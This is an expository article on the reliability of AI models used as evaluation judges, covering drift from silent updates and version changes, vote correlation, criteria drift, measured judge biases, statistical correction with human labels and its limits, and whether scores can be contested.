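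An outsider who notices different verdicts therefore can't easily prove that an update caused them, and good evidence about real silent updates is hard to get. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a silent update by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of scores. Li's monitor repeatedly gives the judge the same old answers, called anchors, which have fixed human labels. A decline in the product can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the labels changes, the judge must have changed.

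The monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A stricter prompt was harder to diagnose because it immediately lowered the product's scores too, but the monitor still identified the right cause in 110 of 120 runs. The usual practice of repeating a significance test after every new score raised false alarms in 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance to mistake noise for a change. A real silent update may be smaller than a switch between two models, though, and take longer to detect.

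### Replacing one judge with another

A newer judge may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces, although developers often expect it to be stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had older and newer models mark the same 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The direction of the change varied, even among models from the same company.

| Old and new judge | Average change in marks, out of 1,000 |
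|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good year groups, its scores would have fallen by 133 points, and it might have blamed the teachers.

An average can also hide a more serious change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on several hundred research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was mostly just more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when asked to list defects, it found more in the flawed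 ones. Only its scores had stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad, so a user who read a few of its explanations would probably not have noticed the problem.

Suppose a research programme selects the 30 percent of proposals that a model judge scores highest. Changing the judge's version replaced 37 percent of the selected proposals when the judge was Qwen, 39 percent when it was Gemma and 59 percent when it was Mistral. Scoring the proposals again with the same version also changes the list, so the new version added about 12 percentage points of this turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

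In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked whether replacing a judge makes the verdicts more accurate. The judges they tested were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. Two other models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as references.

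| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar: pairs of answers designed to mislead judges | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM: pairs of answers to varied requests | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena: pairs with human votes | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict: technical answers graded on three levels | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

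The largest Qwen3 model was much more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar, but most of the gain came between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, where accuracy rose to 61.7 percent. After correction for multiple comparisons, only this step was statistically significant, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On the three datasets of paired answers, no MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points.

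Switching between MiniMax releases may change scores. Two judges that are each right about 80 percent of pairs can disagree on up to 40 percent of them if they make mistakes on different pairs. Yang and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers in each LLMBar pair. This reversed 32.0 percent of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and 11.7 to 14.7 percent of those from the MiniMax releases, with the newest release at 14.7 percent. If an evaluator always shows the new system's answer second, changing the judge can therefore change the score simply because the new judge is more or less sensitive to order.

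The software around a judge can also change scores. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and debating a stronger partner raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy by up to 31.7 points. But their program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and didn't save the raw replies, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from debating and how much from fixing unreadable replies.

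### Why repeated votes add little

One remedy for an inconsistent judge is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. If each vote is independent and right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time would reach 89.6 percent with three votes and 94.2 percent with five.

A judge tends to repeat its mistakes. If it always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right and the other 20 wrong, a majority vote of three is still right 80 percent of the time. The error correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes on each question are always all right or all wrong.

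Yang and colleagues use ρ to adjust the prediction. They let the chance of a correct vote, q, vary from question to question according to a beta distribution:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

They then calculate how likely a majority of K votes is to be right at each value of q, and average over the distribution. The mean of q is still p, but as ρ rises, more questions have a q close to 0 or 1, and on those another vote almost always repeats the last one. For a judge with p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, the adjusted prediction is 80.5 percent with three votes and 80.7 percent with five.

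On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3. The formula for independent votes missed the juries' real accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while the prediction adjusted for ρ missed by 0.8 and 0.4. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the jurors' own votes, so these small errors show a good fit more than a successful forecast. Juries of different models also did worse than the formula for independent votes would predict.

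Repeated votes make a verdict steadier. Zhu and Zhang estimate from a simulation that two rankings, each merged from five runs, would be identical 98 percent of the time. Sunkavalli found that averaging several marks from one judge made essay scores more consistent but no closer to the human mark.

### When evaluators change the criteria

A score's meaning changes when people change the rubric, even if the judge is perfectly stable. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this, and found that developers quickly revised their criteria as they graded a model's outputs, because reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats this drift as normal and criticises tools that make users state all their criteria in advance.

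The new criteria aren't always clearly better. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts first wrote criteria from their own knowledge. After seeing some outputs, they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability. They may have remembered something important or reacted to quirks of those outputs. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), some participants made their criteria more general to cover more cases.

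People can also read the same criteria differently over time. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) mostly took chatbots' answers literally in the first round. In the second round, they paid more attention to references but had no consistent way of judging them. They had become more familiar with the criteria, though this didn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate.

Studies like these are hard to convert into points, but the effect can be large. Suppose 80 of 100 answers pass, and the team then decides that every answer must cite a source. If 15 of the 80 don't, the pass rate falls to 65 percent, even though the judge and the system haven't changed. The new rule may well be an improvement, but the team has to regrade the old answers before comparing scores. *Who Validates the Validators?* recommends something similar, and regrading is much less work with a model judge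 than it would be for a teacher marking essays by hand.

### Linking old scores to new ones

Regrading old answers also helps when the judge changes. Suppose last quarter's system passed 70 percent of its tasks under the old judge. The team has since replaced the judge, and this quarter's system passes 66 percent under the new one. The system seems to have become 4 points worse. The team then has the new judge rescore last quarter's saved answers, and only 62 percent pass. The apparent fall has two parts:

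66 − 70 = (66 − 62) + (62 − 70) = 4 − 8

The new judge scores last quarter's answers 8 points lower than the old judge did. When the same judge scores both systems, the new system scores 4 points higher than the old one.

This assumes that the new judge's error is the same for both systems. Let b₁ be the number of points by which the judge overstates last quarter's true pass rate and b₂ the number by which it overstates this quarter's. The true improvement is then

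4 − (b₂ − b₁)

If the judge is 5 points too harsh on both systems, the errors cancel and the improvement is still 4 points. But if it is 2 points too harsh on the old system and 3 points too generous to the new one, the new system is actually 1 point worse. Human labels for some of each system's answers would show which case is closer to the truth. The team also needs enough tasks. If each quarter's score came from 500 different tasks, the margin of error on the 4-point difference would be about 6 points either way. Using the same tasks in both quarters would usually narrow that margin.

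A team that didn't save last quarter's answers can use anchors that the old judge has already scored. The team has the new judge score the same anchors and takes the average difference as the change in strictness. In Sunkavalli's data, using 100 anchor essays with human marks reduced the false drop of 133 points to 0.1 on average, although the correction from any one set could be off by about 13 points. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the 19-point change between Opus versions took about 100.

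Adding a constant can't fix a judge like Gemma 4, which became harsher on weak work and more lenient on strong work. Zhang and Yang recommend checking for this with about 200 test calls before a new judge scores anything important. If only the overall strictness has changed, the team can adjust the scores. If the order has changed, the team should rescore the old work. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same mark, the team shouldn't use it. Even when only the strictness has changed, adjusting the scores leaves some errors. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put 33 percent of the proposals on different sides of a cut-off, and adjusting the scores with anchors reduced this only to 19 percent.

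### What it costs to keep an old judge

Providers can withdraw hosted models. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the study, and Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison when Google's platform stopped offering an older Gemini model. A team can avoid having to replace its judge by keeping a copy of an open-weight model.

Running an open-weight judge on one's own server doesn't remove random variation. Zhu and Zhang did this using software designed to give the same result regardless of how many requests it handles at once. When the server was otherwise idle, two runs gave the same ranking 98.7 percent of the time, not counting malformed replies. With eight other streams of requests running, this fell to 89.3 percent, little better than the best commercial provider's rate.

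The larger problem is that the systems under test keep changing. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose its agreement with people because the cases it sees have changed. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this for models given extra training as judges. They trained three open models, using three methods on each, to pick the correct one of two answers to a competition mathematics problem. Some judges learned from the answers of older, weaker models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and others from the answers of newer models, which solved 42 to 50 percent.

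All nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of the drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But judges trained on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than the older judges, so outdated training was also a cause. On older answers, the newer judges scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the older judges. A team that updates its judge can therefore use the new one to rescore old answers without losing much accuracy, although individual verdicts may change.

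New questions caused more trouble. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to questions from their training and on answers to questions they had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 10.2 points. Replacing leaked questions with fresh ones may therefore make a specially trained judge less accurate. The judges were small by current standards, and most evaluators use general models without such training, so the exact figures may not carry over.

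Further training on newer answers is a compromise. One method cut the Llama judge's loss on newer answers from 5.5 points to 2.9. But retraining changes the judge, so its new scores need to be linked to the old ones.

A panel of different models can reduce the effect of replacing one judge. If three judges' pass rates count equally and one judge's replacement is 9 points stricter, the panel's score falls by only 3 points, and the other two judges' steady pass rates show that the system being evaluated didn't cause the fall. However, the panel costs about three times as much to run, and a provider might alter or withdraw any of its three models. Yang and colleagues' results on mixed juries also suggest that the panel will be less accurate than its size implies.

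### How fixed metrics drift

A fixed metric avoids many of these problems because its rule stays the same, but the meaning of its scores can still change.

Leaked questions are the clearest example of a score changing when ability doesn't. Suppose a model can answer 70 percent of a test's questions, and the answers to a random fifth of the questions then leak into its training data. If it memorises those answers, it scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76 percent, a gain of 6 points with no gain in ability. Software changes can also shift scores, as they did for COMET. And once systems score near a test's maximum, small differences between their scores may no longer reflect ability. Judges' scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the ten systems in Ayyagari's study an average of 9.58 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

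Scores from fixed metrics also vary randomly, because the systems being scored can answer differently each time. *MARO* (2026) cites research in which improvements reported on small tests were no larger than the variation between runs. The choice of questions adds further variation. In Ayyagari's Arena-Hard ranking by Gemini, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring systems were too close to separate with confidence, and they would have been just as hard to separate if Gemini had never changed a verdict.

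A team that moves from a fixed metric to a model judge keeps most of these problems and adds the judge's own, though the judge's are often easier to detect. Rescoring a few dozen old answers will usually show whether the judge has changed, but it can't reveal a leak, because the old answers get the same scores as before.

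## Judge bias and how far it can be corrected

Judge bias is the average difference between the judge's score for a system and that system's true score, and it can persist even if the judge never changes. If careful readers would accept 80 percent of a system's answers and the judge passes 88 percent, the bias is +8 points.

A judge's bias cancels out of a comparison between two systems only if it affects both equally. The best-known biases often affect systems differently because they reward habits that only some systems have.

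### Position, length and family

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, had fifteen models compare answers to factual questions in pairs. They built the answers from true and false statements, so they knew how good each one was, and then added clauses to some of them that sounded authoritative but contained no information. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The resulting estimates imply these probabilities when two answers are equally good:

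| Judge | Chooses the elaborated answer | Chooses the answer shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 73% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 51% |

Elaboration had little effect on the stronger judges, but several of them had a large position bias. That bias did no harm here because the judges saw the answers in both orders, which cancels out a preference for the first one. Sonnet, GPT-5.1 and Opus all found the five best answers in every set of 30. The evidence on the strongest judges is thin, though, because each was tested on only one to three sets of answers.

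The size of a bias also depends on how researchers measure it. In a more direct test, where the answers had equal content, GPT-4o mini chose the elaborated answer every time, but it marked answers down for obvious filler. It seems to have rewarded the appearance of substance rather than length. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges that found almost no preference for longer answers, so simple length bias may be much less of a problem than it was.

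Judges can also prefer their own answers, or those of related models, as Han and Kim found for three of their five judges. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. *Beyond the Surface* compares the judge's scores with those of three other models, but this would miss any preference that all four models share. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It takes questions the judge got wrong and measures how much more often the judge favours its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

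According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), one analysis attributed about 90 percent of judges' apparent preference for their own answers to uncertainty on hard questions. But the remaining bias may extend beyond a judge's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews work in which judges favoured models from the same family, even after researchers adjusted for quality.

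A panel of judges from different companies can balance out such favouritism, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found one such bias. When model judges rated other models' behaviour, their ratings tended to match what those models had reported about themselves, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Length, formatting and enthusiastic wording didn't explain the difference.

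### Biases that follow from a rule

Fixed metrics are biased too. BLEU, for example, penalises paraphrase. Suppose a system translates "Le chat est sur le tapis" as "The cat is on the rug" when the reference has "mat". Five of its six words and four of its five word pairs occur in the reference, so the two-word version of BLEU gives it √(5/6 × 4/5), or 0.82, instead of 1. Anyone can calculate this penalty before testing any system, and it is the same for every system that writes the sentence. BLEU can still favour systems that paraphrase less, but a developer who suspects this can count the synonyms and calculate how much they lowered the score.

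Evaluators have to discover a judge's biases by experiment. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one of which had added source titles and citation markers. The right verdict was a tie, which the judges could choose. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations 85.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9 percent and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2 percent. Source labels had more effect than extra length. An evaluator who knew the exact model, prompt and settings would still have had to think of this test and run it to learn these figures.

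A bias may be large even if people can calculate it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites a 2018 attempt to correct metrics such as BLEU with human ratings. The corrected metrics were only as useful as having about 10 percent more human ratings, because the metrics correlated so weakly with people's judgments of individual answers.

### How a judge's errors become bias

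Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and let b be the share of a system's answers that are good. Let p be the judge's true-positive rate, the share of good answers that it passes, and q its true-negative rate, the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge wrongly passes a share 1 − q of the bad answers, which adds (1 − q)(1 − b) to the system's score. It wrongly fails a share 1 − p of the good answers, which takes away (1 − p)b. The bias is the difference:

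JB = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

An experiment in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) illustrates the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten facts. It credited 10.4 percent of the missing facts and overlooked 0.1 percent of those present. The answers contained 5.45 of the ten facts on average, so b is 0.545 and the formula gives 0.104 × 0.455 − 0.001 × 0.545, or about 0.047. Over ten facts, the formula predicts that Haiku would credit each answer with 0.47 facts too many on average, and Zhu measured 0.46.

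Agreement is a poor guide to bias because it depends on the total number of mistakes, while bias depends on how many more there are of one kind than of the other. Two systems can have the same agreement and opposite biases:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers, out of 100 | 80 | 84 |
| Bad answers the judge passes | 10 | 0 |
| Good answers the judge fails | 0 | 10 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
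| Judge's score | 90% | 74% |

When a judge has 90 percent agreement, system B could be 4 points better than system A but appear 16 points worse, if A's mistakes look convincing and B's correct answers are oddly presented. This is the worst case, and real judges usually accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones from every system, but the agreement figure alone can't rule it out. Dorner and colleagues show that, with an agreement of r, two systems are guaranteed to be ranked correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90 percent agreement. To guarantee the right order for systems 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99 percent for each of them.

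A judge can completely reverse the ranking of systems that are better than it is. Suppose a judge marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, which are right 80 percent of the time. Two better systems get all of those questions right and some of the others, for totals of 85 and 90 percent. The judge marks a system down whenever the system is right and the judge is wrong. It gives credit on the 80 percent that all three get right and on the questions that it and the system both get wrong. The 85 percent system therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95 percent, and the 90 percent system scores 80 + 10 = 90 percent.

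Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79 percent accurate, to mark the ten best models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. When they instead simulated a marker that was only 60 percent accurate but made its mistakes at random, the ranking was almost perfect.

Rankings survive if p and q are the same for every system. The judge's score is then

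(1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b

which rises with b as long as p + q is greater than 1. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.70, the systems at 80 and 84 percent would score 82 and 84.6 percent. The difference shrinks, but the order is right. A judge that likes citations breaks this condition because its q is lower for systems that cite a lot. It passes more of their bad answers.

### Why a steady judge can still be wrong

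Researchers have mostly tested whether judges change their verdicts when they shouldn't, but Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges change them when they should. Some of their edits to scientific claims altered only the format, tone or word order. Others made a claim go further than its evidence, for example by extending a result about one river basin to all basins, or by deleting the word "may". Three people read all 478 edited claims, and Chen and colleagues kept only the edits that at least two of the readers said had the intended effect.

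Seven model judges kept the same verdict on 94.5 percent of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9 percent of edits that altered the meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, detecting 56.1 percent of these, while Llama 4 Scout detected 9.3 percent. The judges detected edits that made a claim cover more cases (38.3 percent) more often than edits that made it sound more certain (26.2 percent). They detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21 percent of the time.

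These figures depend on the cut-off Chen and colleagues used to turn graded scores into verdicts, which they set so that each judge gave the same verdict on at least 90 percent of the harmless edits. A more sensitive cut-off would have caught more changes in meaning but also reacted to more harmless edits. Most of the judges were small, cheap models, and overstatement is only one kind of fault. The paper's abstract reports results from telling a model to be accurate, but its results section lists that experiment as not yet done. Still, the main result matters when such judges are used to compare systems, because a system that overstates its findings would lose few marks for it.

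An ordinary agreement test could easily miss a judge's reliance on surface features. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that looked only at features such as length and punctuation, and it matched 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench. That figure is a better baseline than 50 percent for GPT-4's well-known 85 percent agreement with human votes. RewardBench, another popular set of paired answers, was designed so that judges couldn't do well by choosing the longer answer, but choosing the shorter one is right 59.7 percent of the time.

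Statistics borrowed from educational testing can also mislead. KR-20, a coefficient from classical test theory, measures how consistently the questions on a test rank the people who take it. Evaluators can calculate it from a judge's verdicts without human labels by treating each answer as a test-taker and each checklist item as a question. Zhu got 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts on the science answers and 0.5231 for the true labels, which contain no mistakes. Someone who took 0.52 as Haiku's reliability would think it a poor judge, even though a perfect judge would have scored almost the same.

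KR-20 mostly reflects the answers. For K checklist items with an average correlation of c between them, it is roughly

Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c)

With ten items and a correlation of 0.098, this gives 0.52. The correlation is low because Zhu chose the facts in each answer largely at random, so an answer that contained one fact was only slightly more likely to contain another. In simulations with Haiku's error rate held at 4.72 percent, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

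Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient for the true labels too, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each checklist item. The bias formula also uses these rates, which are 1 − q and 1 − p. They can also show which items to rewrite first. Of 130 checklist items, five accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 mistakes, so rewriting those five might remove a good part of the bias.

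### Correcting the score with human labels

An evaluator can measure the combined effect of a judge's biases, even though nobody can list them all. Prediction-powered inference does this with many judge verdicts and a small number of human labels. The evaluator has people label a random sample of the answers and subtracts the human pass rate on that sample from the judge's. The evaluator then subtracts this difference from the judge's pass rate on the whole pool.

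Suppose a judge passes 88 percent of a large pool, and people label 200 of the answers:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The judge passes 90 percent of the sample and people pass 81 percent, so the estimated bias is 9 points. The corrected score is 88 − 9 = 79 percent.

An evaluator who ignored the judge would have reported 81 percent. The corrected score is lower because the judge passed 90 percent of the sample but only 88 percent of the pool, which suggests that the sample's answers were, by chance, slightly better than usual. The judge's verdicts on thousands of other answers help correct for this.

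Correcting the judge's score with 200 human labels is about as precise as using 300 human labels alone. The variance of a single human label is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154. The precision of the corrected score depends on the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and the human label. The two differ on 22 of 200 answers, and the average difference is 0.09, so the variance is 0.11 − 0.09² = 0.102. The ratio 0.154/0.102 is about 1.5, and the margin of error falls from 5.4 to 4.4 points.

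An evaluator can do slightly better by giving the judge's verdicts a little less weight. Here the best choice is to apply 79 percent of the 2-point adjustment for luck, which gives a score of 79.4 percent and makes each human label as useful as 1.57 labels without the judge. If the judge's verdicts are useless, this method ignores them, so on average it does no worse than human labels alone.

An evaluator can use the method without knowing why the judge is biased, but needs labels for a random sample from the same pool. Labels from last year's system can't be reused because the judge may be biased differently for the new one, so each system needs its own. To compare two systems like this one with a margin of error of 4 points, an evaluator would need about 490 labels for each with the judge, or about 740 without it.

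### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues found that if the judge is right no more often than the system gives good answers, this kind of correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. An evaluator who would have needed 1,000 labels still needs at least 500, even with a million verdicts from the judge.

The number of labels saved depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With a very large pool, the best correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so each label is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it samples answers at random and uses no further information about the judge. In the example with 200 labels, ρ² is 0.364, which gives the figure of 1.57.

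It remains to show that ρ² can't exceed one half. The following argument simplifies one of their proofs. Imagine someone who sees only the judge's verdict and has to guess whether the answer is good. There are four possible strategies. AG stands for the judge's agreement with the truth:

| Strategy | Share of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Follow the judge | 1 − AG |
| Say the opposite | AG |
| Always say "good" | 1 − b |
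| Always say "bad" | b |

If AG is at least ½ and no greater than b, none of these strategies has an error rate below 1 − b, so the guesser can do no better than to ignore the judge and call every answer good.

Now let r be the share of good answers among those that received a particular verdict. The best guess for that verdict is wrong with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller. The larger of the two is at least ½, so their product r(1 − r) is at least half the probability of a wrong guess. Averaged over both verdicts, r(1 − r) is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. This average is the variance in the true labels that remains once the verdict is known. The total variance is b(1 − b), so

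1 − ρ² ≥ ((1 − b)/2) / (b(1 − b)) = 1/(2b) ≥ 1/2

Each label is then worth at most 2b, which can't be more than 2.

In practice the gain is often smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU and found that it stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its confidence instead of a plain verdict helped a little, and Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded a factor of two when judging a model 5 points less accurate than itself. Other studies they review rarely found gains above 50 percent. The limit doesn't apply to the example with 200 labels, because the judge agrees with people on 89 percent of the answers and the system is right on only 81 percent, but the gain there is still well below a factor of two.

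### Where the limit doesn't apply

The limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If checking is much easier, a judge can be far more accurate than the system. Suppose a system is right 80 percent of the time and a judge grades 99 percent of its answers correctly, with its errors split evenly between false passes and false failures. Each human label used alongside the judge then gives about as much information as 16 labels would without it. Giving the judge a reference answer is one way to make checking easier, as Zheng and colleagues found for mathematics questions. However, many of the tasks that are easiest to check have a clear right answer, and a fixed metric may do just as well on those. Evaluators need judges most for open-ended work, where checking is less obviously easy.

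The limit also doesn't apply to comparisons between two closely matched systems. Each system wins about half the time, so b is about 0.5, and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. If the judge's mistakes are evenly divided between the two systems, 85 percent agreement makes each human label worth 1.96 labels, 90 percent makes it worth 2.8, and 95 percent makes it worth 5.3. But people often agree with one another only about 80 percent of the time on such comparisons, so 95 percent agreement with a human label is hard to reach.

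A system that nearly always fails is no easier to evaluate than one that nearly always succeeds, because the proof also works with "good" and "bad" exchanged. If only 10 percent of answers are good, calling every answer bad is right 90 percent of the time, and the limit applies to any judge that isn't more accurate than that.

It could also help to choose which answers to label instead of sampling them at random, for instance by treating each subject separately. The judge might be better than the system it evaluates at law, even if it is worse overall. Dorner and colleagues tested this on the 57 subjects in MMLU. The gain stayed below a factor of two in every subject when GPT-4 judged stronger models. When Claude judged GPT-4, a weaker model, the gain exceeded two in only six subjects.

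*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the estimate be unbiased. It uses the human labels to set plausible ranges for the judge's error rates, then finds the system failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. If a range is wrong, the estimate will be slightly off, but it varies less from one sample to the next. Total error, which counts both bias and variation between samples, fell by up to 9 percent compared with similar methods, and by up to 30 percent compared with the best alternative when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The improvement was largest when there were few labels.

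All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply equally to crowdworkers, whose labels are also of little value if the workers are less accurate than the system under test. As systems improve, evaluators will need experts who are better than the system, and fewer people will qualify for each task.

### Corrections without human labels

Since labels are expensive, many evaluators try to remove a known bias directly. A common approach is to fit a statistical model to the judge's choices and subtract the effect of length. Xu and colleagues show that this can't work from the comparisons alone. In the usual model, the probability that the judge prefers answer A, shown first, to answer B is

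σ(θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is its length, c is the judge's preference for length, and κ is its preference for the first answer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose long answers beat short ones 73 percent of the time. This could be because the long answers are better by one unit and the judge is unbiased, or because the answers are equally good and c is 1. Both explanations predict the same choices, as does any mixture of the two.

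Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. Xu and colleagues used 26 times as many and learned nothing more about c. The statistical model still produces an estimate, but only under the assumption that length is unrelated to quality. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because the same pair can be shown in both orders.

The correction worked well where the assumption was true. In the sets of 30 answers, where Xu and colleagues had added the empty clauses regardless of quality, it raised the share of the five best answers that Llama 3.1 8B found from 50 to 82 percent. It made no difference for the strongest judges, which had already found all five. On a set of news summaries in which the longer ones were better, the correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52 to 43 percent. Correcting a judge this way may therefore penalise systems for being thorough.

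Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with length bias. An evaluator who controls the answers can write each one in a short and a long version with the same content. If the judge prefers the long version, quality can't be the reason. Otherwise, the evaluator can collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 60 sets of answers, although the true failure rate could be as high as 6 percent. But the test was so cautious that even with 40 labels, only 59 percent of corrections passed in cases where length was misleading the judge.

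Telling the judge to ignore the bias is simpler, but it can make the judge worse at distinguishing between answers. Zhao and colleagues gave judges increasingly strict instructions to disregard citations. Under the strictest version, the judges no longer preferred a worse answer because it had citations, and they still recognised at least 93 percent of clearly wrong answers. But they became worse at comparing answers that both reached the right conclusion when one left out a step in the reasoning. Two people checked 100 such pairs and agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 of them.

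Without added instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete answer almost every time. When told to put correctness first, Claude chose it only 71.5 percent of the time and called most of the rest ties. Under the strictest instruction, which told judges to declare a tie when the substance was equal, GPT-5.5 chose it just 2 percent of the time. The judges' original choices on these pairs were correct, so the instructions meant to correct bias made their judgments much worse.

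Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost distinctions with two model calls. The first rewrites both answers in a standard form without citations and notes any missing support, and the second compares the results. The commercial judges then chose the better answer 97 to 100 percent of the time. But this method costs five to six times as much as a single call, and the first call may already do much of the judging when it notes what is missing.

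Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, try to limit the effect of bias instead of removing it. They measure how much a judge's scores move after a change such as reformatting the answers, then compress the scores and add random noise. A similar change is then very unlikely to move the scores by more than a chosen amount. Across four older judges, the new rankings correlated 61 to 99 percent with the original ones.

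The guarantee covers only the set of answers tested and biases no larger than those measured. The high correlations with the original rankings are also only limited reassurance, because the biased judges produced those rankings. If a judge had ranked its own company's model first for no good reason, a method that preserved the ranking would have kept it first.

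## Contestability, or whether a score can be challenged

Evidence that a judge is biased on average doesn't change anyone's score. A company that has lost a comparison has to show that its own score is wrong and get someone to correct it. Contestability is the capacity to do this, and a challenge succeeds only if five conditions hold:

1. The challenger can see the item, including the system's answer and any answer key.
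2. The challenger knows the rule that turned the answer into a score.
3. The challenger can repeat the scoring.
4. The challenger can point to an error that both sides recognise as an error.
5. The challenger can reach someone with the power to correct the score.

Suppose the key to an arithmetic test gives 7 × 8 as 54, so a system that answers 56 loses a point. Its developer can see the question and the key, knows that a program compares the answer with the key, and can run the program again. The developer can also prove with a calculator that the key is wrong. But the system gets its point only if the people who maintain the test correct the key.

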